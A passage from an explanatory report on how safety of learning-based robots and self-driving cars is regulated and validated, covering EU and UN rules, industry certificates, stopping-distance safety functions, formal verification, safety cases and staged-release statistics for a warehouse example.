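The regulation makes an exception for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines that have such systems built in. An independent body must assess these. The exception applies to learning systems that perform safety functions, not to every robot with a trained policy. The warehouse robot's maker could still do its own assessment if a conventional scanner and stop protect people, even though a neural network decides every movement. But if a learning system detects the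 people, an outside body would have to assess that system. The wording doesn't make clear whether a network that performs a safety function but stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as self-evolving, and so needs outside assessment.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a failure rate. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery, and the product needs an outside assessment. The provider must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen before testing. But the Act lets the provider choose suitable thresholds, and a threshold for missed detections does not set a limit on injuries.

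In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. For AI built into regulated products, they now begin in August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will therefore be the more important of the two laws for a robot maker from January 2027 until at least that date.

### Self-driving cars

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection but have not traditionally covered how well software drives. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, can investigate afterwards and order a recall. Federal investigators looked into Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, only after the software was on the road. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

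Countries that follow the United Nations system, including EU members and Japan, approve each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the manufacturer's evidence and tests the car in situations such as a vehicle cutting in. The car must avoid crashes that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. UN negotiators have since worked on broader rules for automated driving, which give a large role to the manufacturer's safety case.

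Approval before sale could catch a fault like the one with the school buses, but only if the examiners included a school bus in their tests. The American system relies more on driving on public roads to reveal such faults. Waymo has a long driverless record partly because it could start driving without federal approval.

### What one certificate covers

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces what the company calls the first safety certification of a fast industrial arm that works without a fence. SGS Fimko, the Finnish branch of the testing company SGS, issued the certificate. The arm carries up to 5 kilograms, reaches 90 centimetres and moves at up to 10 metres per second. Built-in sensors detect people and objects near the arm, which then adjusts its speed.

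The headline mentions ISO 10218, but the announcement later specifies Part 1, so the certificate covers only the arm itself. Part 2, which covers the application, is left to whoever installs the arm. This is normal because Mantis can't know what each customer will put in the gripper, but it is a serious limitation for an arm this fast. At full speed, a 5-kilogram load has as much energy as if dropped from about 5 metres, so people's safety depends on the arm slowing down before it reaches them. If a customer uses the arm to pick up a wide sheet of metal, somebody has to check that it still slows down early enough.

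Mantis also reports that the arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to performance level d. Each may fail dangerously 0.1 to 1 times per million hours. If the functions shared no parts, together they would average 4.7 to 47 dangerous failures per million hours. The real total is probably lower, because many presumably depend on the same sensors and processors. These are rates of failure, not injury, and Mantis doesn't publish an injury rate.

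The company describes its technology as "proprietary Physical AI", but it's unclear from the announcement whether the certified detection system includes a trained network. A buyer should find out, because a level d rating under a standard with no specific requirements for AI would be weak evidence about a network's mistakes. The buyer would also want to check the exact functions, software version and conditions of use listed on the certificate.

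Some certificates cover far less. SGS (2026) announced an "ISO 10218 cybersecurity certification" for Dobot, a Chinese maker of robot arms. SGS's assessors checked areas such as access control, secure communication and software updates, and confirmed that Dobot's CR 30H arms meet the cybersecurity elements of Part 1. The announced assessment did not include measuring the arms' stopping distances or contact forces, though someone who remembers only that they have an ISO 10218 certificate might assume it did.

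### Private inspection laboratories

Private companies such as SGS, TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions do much of the outside checking, usually for a fee from the manufacturer. This creates some conflict of interest, because a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. But it can also lose its reputation and accreditation if it passes dangerous ones.

NVIDIA's laboratory has a more direct interest in the result because it inspects how customers have used NVIDIA's own Halos components. NVIDIA lists 43 members of the laboratory: 16 work on self-driving vehicles, 23 on robots and four on both. Agility has joined and is using NVIDIA's computer and safety software in the system that will detect people around its Digit humanoid.

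The practical case for the laboratory is good. A robot maker normally has to combine parts from many suppliers and show that they are safe together. According to Design World, NexCOBOT, a robotics supplier and one of the first robotics companies to join, believes a shared platform could cut development and certification from four or five years to as little as two. That forecast comes from a company that sells parts for the platform, so the exact saving is doubtful. But reusing parts that have already been checked is accepted practice, and ISO 13849-1 explicitly allows it. NVIDIA's engineers also know their own hardware better than an outside inspector would, and may spot a wrong connection that the inspector would miss.

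NVIDIA profits when more robots use its platform, so its inspectors might be reluctant to report a fault in the platform or to conclude that a customer would be safer with a competitor's components. Even honest inspectors may share the assumptions of the colleagues who designed the system. If those assumptions are wrong, the same mistake could end up in robots from many companies, all of which had passed the same inspection.

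NVIDIA also helps write the standards. It says that it is the convenor for IEC 61508, a basic standard on functional safety, and for ISO/IEC TS 22440, the specification on AI, and that it contributes to the new standard for balancing robots. Standards committees need people who understand the technology, and a convenor can't dictate the result because ISO standards require agreement among many parties. However, NVIDIA would benefit if the final requirements suited the products it already sells.

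ANAB's accreditation and the final certification by outside agencies offer some protection. NVIDIA also reports that TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have assessed its safety work. The value of these checks depends on whether the outside certifier re-examines the platform or largely accepts NVIDIA's inspection. A warehouse operator could ask the certifier which tests it ran itself and whether any involved the complete robot with people nearby.

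## What evidence besides testing can support a safety claim?

A robot maker may not need to prove that its trained policy is safe. The main alternative is to let the policy move the robot and add a small, separate safety function that slows or stops the robot when somebody comes too close. The policy can then make mistakes around people as long as the safety function can always override it. Makers can also prove some properties of a controller mathematically and set out all their evidence in a written safety case.

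### Stopping in time

The warehouse robot's safety function has to know how close a person can get before the robot must react. Suppose the robot moves at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at a steady rate a, while a worker walks towards it at speed w. The robot travels vt before it starts braking and v²/(2a) while it brakes. The worker keeps walking until it stops. The robot must therefore react when the worker is at least this far away:

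S = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a)

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 4.2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.42 metres before it stops. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.73 metres, so S is 1.15 metres, plus an allowance for sensor errors.

Stopping for everyone who passes within about a metre would waste a lot of time, so the safety function can slow the robot first. At 0.375 metres per second, the speed that met the 300-newton force limit in the earlier contact example, S is 0.36 metres. If the robot starts to slow when the worker is 1.35 metres away, it reaches that speed in time and has to stop only if the worker comes within 0.36 metres.

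These distances don't depend on what the policy has learned. A certifier can measure the reaction time and the braking on the warehouse floor, and the measurements remain valid after the developer retrains the policy.

A run-time monitor can apply the same calculation to the policy's commands. Before the motors carry out a command, the monitor checks whether the robot could still stop in time afterwards. If it couldn't, the monitor sends a stop command instead. Agility's humanoid, Digit, has an onboard safety computer that intervenes if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. NVIDIA's safety processor has its own power supply and clocks, physically isolated from the main computer.

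A safety function that is completely separate from the robot's policy has little information about the scene, so it will stop the robot more often than necessary. Amit Goel of NVIDIA told The Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint, that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Frequent communication could prevent needless stops, but if both systems rely on the same mistaken information, the safety function may fail at the same time as the policy.

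### Proving that the detector works

The safety function protects only the people it detects. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about Agility's robots, explains that a humanoid meeting someone in an aisle first has to recognise "a human, not a stone pillar". Relying on the safety function therefore shifts much of what the maker has to prove from the policy to the detector.

That trade is often worthwhile. In the earlier example, a robot needed its protective stop once every 100 hours, and the detector could miss at most one person in 10,000. Showing that the detector meets this limit takes about 30,000 encounters. Testers could stage one a minute, perhaps with dummies, and finish in 500 hours, while an ordinary trial of the fleet would take 3 million hours. The staged encounters would have to resemble real ones, including the awkward postures and bad lighting.

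The policy still matters because it affects how often the robot needs the stop. If a retrained policy makes the robot pass closer to people, so that it needs the stop once every 10 hours, the detector must miss no more than one person in 100,000, and the test grows to 300,000 encounters. The operator would at least see this change quickly, since the fleet would make 50,000 protective stops a year instead of 5,000.

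A second detector can help. FORT Robotics (2026) announced a system that adds sensors around the workplace to those on the robot. A camera on the ceiling might see a worker crouching behind a pallet. Suppose the robot's sensors and the ceiling cameras each miss one person in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But if half of each detector's misses are people in dark clothing in a dim aisle, whom neither can see, both miss at least one person in 200. Testers therefore have to test the two detectors together.

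Making a detector more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms. If a detector checks for people ten times a second and wrongly reports a person in one of every 100,000 checks, each robot stops unnecessarily about once every three hours. The warehouse would have 36 false stops an hour, and its staff would be tempted to switch the detector off.

Even with a perfect detector, the robot can drop a box on someone's foot, and some jobs require contact. In Tech Briefs, the roboticist Melonee Wise points out that mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas humanoids are useful because they touch things. A robot that must stop whenever a worker is within 0.36 metres can't hand that worker a box.

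A maker can rely less on detection by building a robot that can't do much harm. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots with arms, told The Wall Street Journal that its robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. The warehouse robots could also always move at 0.375 metres per second, but they would then take four times as long to cross the building.

### When stopping causes the injury

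A wheeled robot is usually harmless once it stops, but a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is about a metre above the floor, a fall releases about 1,270 joules, almost nine times the energy of its motion at 1.5 metres per second. It could land on anyone within about 1.8 metres, or further away with its arms stretched out. By the calculation above, a robot moving at that speed can wait until a worker is 1.15 metres away before it reacts. If it reacts by cutting its power, it could fall on that worker.

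Agility Robotics' early models had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it lost contact with the controller. Agility later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that in this type of stop, the motors stay powered while the robot slows down and then lose power. Agility concluded that this still did not guarantee people's safety, and kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

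Agility designed Digit 5 to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot can stop or sit down when it detects someone nearby, and that it uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. Sitting down reduces how far it can fall, but takes time and requires working legs. Customers won't get early access until the first half of 2027. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about safety among people. Even 65,000 hours without a serious injury would rule out only serious-injury rates above 46 per million hours.

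Other companies propose similar measures. Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper* describes motors that keep the robot upright during a stop, and a protected zone that changes with where the robot could fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* recommends that robots slow down, take another route or pause, instead of making a full emergency stop by default. Neura's controlled collapse, described earlier, is a similar measure. These are all design descriptions, and none includes a measured injury rate.

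Most of these measures require the robot to keep its balance while it stops, so the battery, leg motors and balance software become part of the safety function and have to be as reliable as the rest of it. If a trained network controls the balance, the maker still has to certify a network, although staying upright is a much narrower task than carrying boxes among people. A controlled stop may also be impossible if the original fault is in a leg. A warehouse with flat floors can avoid most of these problems by choosing robots with wheels.

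### What a mathematical proof covers

In formal verification, engineers prove that a system has some property in every state within a stated range. A tester who starts a robot from 10,000 positions learns how it behaves from those positions, while a proof also covers all the positions in between.

Consider a tiny network that sets a robot's speed, in metres per second, from the distance d to the nearest person, in metres:

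speed = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a certifier wants proof that the speed never exceeds 1.5 when d is between 0 and 2. A verification program calculates that the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. If it treats the terms separately, it can only show that the speed is at most 2, which doesn't yet prove the limit.

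The program therefore splits the range at d = 1. When d is between 0 and 1, the speed is at most 1. Between 1 and 2, the limit is still 2, so the program splits that part at 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, the first term is at most 1.5 and the second is at least 0, which gives a limit of 1.5. Between 1.5 and 2, the first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0.5, which gives the same limit. This proves the property for every distance in the range.

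*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed limits and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Engineers usually want to prove something about the whole moving robot and not only its network. One method uses a barrier function, h, that is positive when the robot is safe. For a robot approaching a shelf, h could be the gap to the shelf minus the robot's stopping distance. The engineer proves that, in every safe state,

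rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. If α is 2 per second and the robot has half a metre to spare, the spare distance can shrink by at most 1 metre per second. With 10 centimetres to spare, it can shrink by at most 20 centimetres per second, and with nothing to spare, it can't shrink at all. A robot that starts with room to stop therefore always has room to stop.

Proofs of stability work in a similar way. The engineer looks for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling until the robot settles into the desired state, such as standing upright. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a system is stable is in general NP-hard even if its neural network has a single neuron, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the problems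 get larger.

#### How large a system can be

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new verification program, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from an established competition. Each problem combines a neural network with equations for a machine such as a car, a drone or a simple mobile robot. In four of the problems, the required property was false and so could not be proved. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the other eight, more than any of the five rival programs did.

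The largest systems it proved safe had six state variables, the numbers that describe the machine at a given moment. In one, a network of about 100 neurons controls a car following another car, and the six variables are each car's position, speed and acceleration. CLIPPER took half a second to prove that the follower keeps a safe distance for five seconds. None of the six programs solved a drone problem with 12 variables and a network of about 200 neurons. A warehouse robot's policy might take in a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, which alone contains 921,600 numbers.

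#### Errors in the model

The proofs are about equations that represent the machine. In the car problem, the car in front brakes at about 2 metres per second squared and nothing disturbs either car. Real drivers can brake several times harder, which the proof doesn't cover. Akinwande and colleagues also followed the competition's advice to advance each simulated machine in short steps and check it only at the end of each step. In the mobile-robot problem, the steps last 0.2 seconds, so a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres between checks and could clip the corner of an obstacle undetected.

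*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), which trains a controller and its stability proof together, likewise assumes that the machine's equations are known. In the warehouse, an engineer could prove that a robot always stops in time if it brakes at 4.2 metres per second squared. That proof, though still correct, would not apply on a wet floor that halves the braking, because the robot would then need to react when the worker is 1.99 metres away instead of 1.15.

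Engineers can allow for such errors by proving the property for every disturbance up to a stated size, as Li and colleagues explain. They must then show that real disturbances never exceed that size. Physical measurements can support such a limit for braking, but there is no comparable limit on what a camera might fail to recognise.

Formal verification is most useful for the safety function, because its rules for slowing and stopping may involve only a few distances and speeds. An engineer could prove that these rules always leave the robot room to stop, given correct sensor readings and a minimum braking rate. Engineers would then have to test how often the readings are wrong and whether the brakes achieve that rate.

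### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single piece of this evidence shows that the warehouse robots meet their injury target. A safety case combines the pieces into a written argument that a product is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Each claim in the argument comes with evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it.

The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving vehicles. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) says that safety cases have since become best practice for these vehicles. The third edition of UL 4600 added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL Standards & Engagement also explains that a proposed American law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require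 makers of self-driving trucks to show in a safety case that the trucks are at least as safe as ordinary ones.

UL 4600 requires certain documents, such as a log of hazards, and lists topics for the team to consider, but it doesn't set a passing score. According to GlobalSpec's *UL Standards & Engagement Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600*, the standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Teams are expected to add whatever else matters for their product.

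A safety case for the warehouse might divide the permitted one serious injury per million hours among four claims:

| Claim | Injuries allowed per million hours | Main evidence | A reason the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot rarely hits a person because it failed to detect them | 0.5 | 60,000 staged encounters without a miss | New winter jackets are harder to see |
| Broken safety parts rarely lead to an injury | 0.1 | Component failure rates and regular checks | The checks don't reveal every fault |
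| Dropped boxes rarely injure anyone | 0.2 | Grip trials and a weight limit | Wet cardboard tears |
| Other hazards rarely injure anyone | 0.2 | Hazard analysis, stress tests and field trials | Nobody thought of a person under the robot |

The reasons for doubt in the last column are as important as the evidence. Engineers call them defeaters, and a good team looks for them before somebody gets hurt. Stress-testing is one of the best ways to find them. If a search program finds that the robot hits a worker who steps backwards from behind a tall box, the team has to fix the fault, exclude the situation from the operating domain, or show that it is rare enough. If a later search finds nothing, that is some evidence for the claim, but only for the kinds of scene that the program could generate.

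The 0.2 in the last row is a judgement, and stress tests can't establish it. Ruling out a higher rate by ordinary trials would take 15 million hours without such an injury, or about 17 years for a hundred robots running day and night. Writing the figure down at least lets other people challenge it.

Splitting the target also makes the tests longer. If the evidence for each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance of being misled on at least one claim could be as high as 20%. To keep the total at 5%, the team could allow each claim a 1.25% chance. The detector would then need about 88,000 encounters without a miss instead of 60,000.

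Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes how the company builds its case that its service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards into three layers: the design of the vehicle and its equipment, the car's behavior in traffic, and the operation of the service. It intends to update the case as the software and service change. The school-bus violations involved at least two of these layers, since the first fault was in the driving software and the January 2026 violation followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

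### Can a safety case be trusted?

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product, so it has a reason to collect favourable evidence and stop looking for problems. The result can be a long document written to persuade, which is harder to check than a test score.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. The safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. A careful safety case could have revealed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

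The usual safeguard against false claims in a safety case is independent review by people whose job is to look for errors in those claims. But according to ANSI, UL 4600 assessments concentrate on whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed. A case can meet both criteria and still rest on a false claim. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which supported it without checking it properly. Reviewers need access to the raw data, enough time to examine it, and the right to run tests they choose themselves. It also helps if their pay doesn't depend on their conclusion.

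If those conditions are met, a safety case has an advantage over a test score because it shows what the maker assumed and which risks it accepted. Before the crash, a reviewer with a complete and honest hazard log could have found out whether Cruise had missed the risk or accepted it.

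## How could a validation standard for robots be set?

Independent reviewers can judge a safety case only if somebody has decided how much evidence is enough. No standard yet specifies this for robots that work among people, but California has begun to do so for self-driving cars. In April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules requiring companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy their cars commercially. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers of ordinary-sized cars must cover 50,000 miles in each phase and prepare a safety case. A standard for the warehouse robots would require similar choices, beginning with how much harm to accept.

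### How much risk to accept

To grant a deployment permit, the DMV must find that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk". *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules never define the phrase. This leaves room for judgement but gives companies little guidance on what they have to show. A standard could instead set an absolute limit, such as the warehouse's one serious injury per million hours, or require the robots to be at least as safe as whatever they replace.

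Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that this comparison is usually based on deaths. They think it should also cover injuries and any shift of risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people. The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock point out that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that only just beat human drivers one year could fall behind them later.

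In the warehouse, the natural comparison is with forklifts, but the result depends on whether injuries are counted per hour or per box moved. Suppose a forklift driver moves three times as many boxes an hour as a robot, and both seriously injure someone once per million hours. The robots would then cause three times as many injuries for the same work. And if the forklifts were dangerous, robots could match their injury rate and still injure people too often. The warehouse probably needs both an absolute limit on injuries per hour and a comparison with forklifts per box.

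### Where the permission applies

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each company to name the operating domain of its cars and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside it. The company's test miles must also come from throughout that domain.

A robot maker would prefer a broad domain because it could sell more robots, but a broad domain can hide places where there is little evidence of safety. Suppose the warehouse robots spend 1% of their time on a wet loading dock. Three million hours without an injury would include 30,000 hours there, enough to rule out only rates above 100 injuries per million hours on the dock. The certifier should either exclude the dock or ask for separate trials there.

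### Who tests, and on which scenes

Robocurve, the start-up that scores AI models on real robots, gives away its testing software and wants benchmarks that anyone can reproduce, according to Y Combinator. Public test scenes let developers check disputed results and let outsiders criticise the test, but they also let developers tune their robots to it, sometimes by accident. Koopman and Wagner warn that careless data management can lead a team to train a system on the data meant for validating its safety.

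A certifier could publish a few example scenes and the rules for generating scenes, but keep the scenes for each test secret until the test is over. Developers would know what to prepare for without knowing the exact scenes, and outsiders could examine past tests.

Robocurve is independent of the large laboratories, but its two-person team measures whether robots can do jobs, not whether they hurt people. In an early trial, it found that Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose AI model, could control robot arms well enough to finish simple tasks. A safety test would need the same independence and far more equipment.

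To pay for validation, a public body could collect a fixed fee from each maker and assign the laboratory itself, which would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when makers hire their own. In California, the company writes the safety case and the DMV evaluates it, with help from outside experts if it wants. That arrangement works only if the agency knows enough to question the safety case.

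### When simulated results should count

California lets companies support an updated safety case with simulation as well as road tests, but it still sets a minimum road mileage. A robot standard could be more specific by treating simulated failures differently from simulated passes. If the simulated robot hits a person, the developer would have to fix the fault or show that the real robot doesn't have it. A simulated pass would count only for quantities such as stopping distance, where physical measurements have shown how large the simulator's error can be.

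Koopman and Wagner give an example of why a large simulation can't replace operating experience. They imagine a company that uses 100 million miles of recorded driving to build a 10-billion-mile simulation, then checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each happening on average once every 100 million miles. By chance, about 18 kinds would be missing from the recordings, so the simulation might not contain them either. In use, one of those 18 would occur about every 5.5 million miles.

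### How many trials, and when to stop

The number of trials needed depends on the confidence level, which varies by industry. Kalra and Paddock report that 95% and 99% are common, but that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At 50%, the warehouse fleet would need only 690,000 hours without an injury instead of 3 million, but a fleet whose injury rate was exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

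California's minimum mileage can't establish much about injury risk. Completing the required 100,000 miles without an injury would rule out only rates above 30 injury crashes per million miles, about 20 times the rate of police-reported injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. The mileage is therefore an entry requirement, and the DMV has to judge risk mostly from the safety case.

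A standard also has to specify before the trial how an injury affects the result. A test that allows no injuries takes 3 million hours, and one that allows a single injury takes 4.7 million. If the certifier starts with the shorter test and switches to the longer one after an injury, a fleet whose injury rate is at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The certifier can bring this back to 5% by requiring 3.7 million hours with no injury or, failing that, 5 million with only one. Under this rule, a fleet with an injury rate one-tenth of the limit would pass 92% of the time, compared with 74% under the 3-million-hour test.

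### Kolhar's five levels

Kolhar proposes to choose tests according to how a robot produces its behaviour. The table summarises his classification.

| Level | How the robot works | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person steers it remotely | Conventional test suites, with the real hardware connected to a simulation |
| 1 | It imitates recorded demonstrations | The same, plus situations unlike the demonstrations |
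| 2 | It pauses when unsure, asks for help and learns from the correction | Whether it notices its own uncertainty, and whether each correction changes it safely |
| 3 | It judges its own successes and failures and learns from them | Mathematical limits on what it may try while learning, and simulated stress tests before real use |
| 4 | It finds its own solutions by trial and error | Random and hostile scenes on a large scale, and checks on what it must never do |

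The classification is useful at Level 2, for example, because a robot that asks for help might pass every ordinary test yet fail to notice when it needs help, or learn the wrong lesson from a correction. Kolhar wants developers to record and review every human intervention, since each one may reveal a weakness. He also considers fleets whose robots share what they learn. One compromised robot could spread a harmful update to the others, so testers would have to attack the sharing process as well as test the resulting policy.

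However, the levels don't measure danger. A 129-kilogram humanoid under remote control is at level 0 and can still fall on somebody, while a level 4 robot the size of a vacuum cleaner could do little harm. It is also unclear which level applies to a policy that learned by trial and error in simulation but stopped learning before delivery. A standard could use Kolhar's levels to choose which kinds of test to run, but it would need a separate scale for how badly the robot could hurt someone.

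### Retesting and expiry

According to Covington, a company in California must seek a modified permit if it makes any of seven kinds of change, ranging from a different level of automation to different days of operation. For an ordinary-sized car, the company must then update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles. A fixed distance is easy to enforce, but it doesn't depend on how large the change is.

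For the warehouse, the retest could depend on what has changed. A new braking system would require new measurements of stopping distance. A retrained policy would have to repeat the simulated stress tests alongside the old version for comparison, then build up experience among people again. If the operator replaced the policy every year, the fleet would never have more than 500,000 hours on one version. The fleet's record on any one version could then never rule out rates below 6 injuries per million hours.

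*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods that keep some of the older evidence. They carry confidence over from the old version if the assessor has grounds to believe that the new one is better. But after retraining, it may be that nobody knows whether the new policy is better around people.

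Faster testing would at least make developers less tempted to skip retests. The robot maker ABB and the Norwegian research laboratory Simula are working on this in the ConCerT project. Simula's *Automating the safety testing of manufacturing robots* reports that the partners aim to cut the time needed to certify one safety module from about 11 days of manual work to one or two days. A developer who certified a module every month would then spend 12 to 24 days a year on it instead of about 132.

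Simula's *ConCerT* describes a project that runs from 2026 to 2029. The researchers plan to use AI to look for gaps in earlier results and choose new tests, which they would run in cloud simulations and on physical robots. They would also introduce faults deliberately, including some that would be too risky or slow to produce by hand. They use "continuous certification" to mean building these tests into development so that the robot meets the certification requirements at all times.

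The project has not yet achieved the shorter time it aims for, and it starts with painting robots, whose work is much more predictable than carrying boxes among people. If it succeeds, retesting a protective stop could become routine, but the project would not provide the hours of experience among people that a new policy needs.

Certificates should also expire even if the software has not changed. If no robot in the trial ran for more than 10,000 hours, the trial provides no direct evidence about worn joints at 15,000. A robot's certificate could lapse once it has run for longer than any robot tested, unless the operator has since tested robots with more hours. An annual review could cover changes in the building and in workers' habits.

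Kalra and Paddock argue for planning such reviews from the start, an approach called planned adaptive regulation. Regulators would set up pilot studies to produce new evidence, schedule reviews of it by safety boards, and change the requirements based on the findings. This would suit robots better than a fixed rulebook, since nobody yet knows which near misses best predict injuries. But companies need some warning of new requirements, and regulators would have to be as willing to tighten the rules as to relax them.

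### Staged release

In a staged release, the certifier issues a limited permit, monitors the robots and allows more of them as evidence accumulates. The table shows how this could work for the warehouse under the rule of 3.7 million hours without an injury. The robots do the same work at the same speed in every stage, because hours of slow or easy work would be weaker evidence for the next stage. Each limit in the fourth column is a separate 95% bound.

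| Stage | Robots | Hours permitted | Injury rate ruled out by the end, per million hours | Chance of an injury if the fleet is exactly at the target | Chance if it is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14,400 | Above 208 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 2 | 20 | 50,000 | Above 47 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 3 | 50 | 250,000 | Above 9.5 | 22% | 92% |
| 4 | 100 | 3.4 million | Above 0.8 | 97% | Almost 100% |

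The early stages catch very dangerous robots before there are many of them. A fleet with ten times the permitted injury rate has only a 4% chance of reaching stage 4 without seriously injuring anybody. The first three stages take 21 months on the two-shift schedule, but stage 4 takes almost seven years, so a single warehouse might never finish it with the same software. Ten warehouses with 100 robots each could finish it together in about eight months, provided the warehouses were similar.

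#### Choosing the size of each step

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to decide how much operation to permit next. It calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the chance of an accident stays below an agreed level. Each period without an accident extends the horizon. A larger fleet uses it up sooner. A horizon of 50,000 hours lasts six months with 20 robots and five weeks with 100.

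Their method starts from how confident an assessor is that the robots have no fault that could seriously injure anybody. If the assessor is 90% sure, the chance of an injury while the clean record grows fivefold, roughly as it does in stages 2 and 3, is at most 5.5%, even under the least favourable assumption about the remaining 10%. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the chance could be as high as 33%. The same clean record can therefore justify the next stage for a simple, well-understood robot but not for a new humanoid.

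Bishop and colleagues treat accidents as independent events, which they consider a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, without this assumption, a conservative assessor's confidence can rise at first as failure-free tests accumulate, but then peak and fall towards zero. One possible explanation is that a very long clean record may mean only that the robots keep repeating the same easy work. A permit should therefore require testing in varied conditions, such as night shifts and the busy weeks before Christmas, as well as a minimum number of hours.

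#### After one injury

Suppose a robot seriously injures a worker halfway through stage 3, after about 190,000 hours in total. The operator stops the whole fleet, because every robot runs the same policy, and gives the logs to an independent investigator. The injury counts even if the operator blames the worker, unless the plan excluded that kind of event in advance. This rule prevents the operator from explaining away each injury as it happens.

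If the investigator finds a fault in the policy, the developer fixes it and the new version goes back to stage 1. The certifier must record each restart as another attempt at the test.

If the investigator finds nothing to fix and the safety case still holds, the fleet can resume at stage 3, but it has to stay there longer. Ruling out rates above 9.5 per million hours takes about 500,000 hours in total instead of 314,400, which adds nine months with 50 robots. The final certificate requires 5 million hours instead of 3.7 million. A second serious injury ends the trial, and the robots go back behind barriers.

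### Is this an experiment on workers?

A staged release exposes workers to a machine before anyone has shown that it meets the safety target. The usual defense is that no laboratory can supply millions of hours of real work. Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in which only deployment can remove the uncertainty that makes deployment hard to justify. They would allow deployment if testing and careful engineering already give good reason to expect acceptable safety and the company then monitors every incident and near miss. They reject the excuse that a company can start with low standards because later updates will fix the bugs.

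Koopman's talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) opposes a weaker version of staged release, in which a clean record is the only reason for continuing. He argues that this exposes the public to undue risk and that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. The warehouse figures support him, because the true rate could still be 208 injuries per million hours at the end of stage 1. At that rate, the 20 robots in stage 2 would seriously injure somebody after about two and a half weeks, on average. The safety case therefore has to justify moving to stage 2, since the clean hours can't, and the certifier should review it again before each stage.

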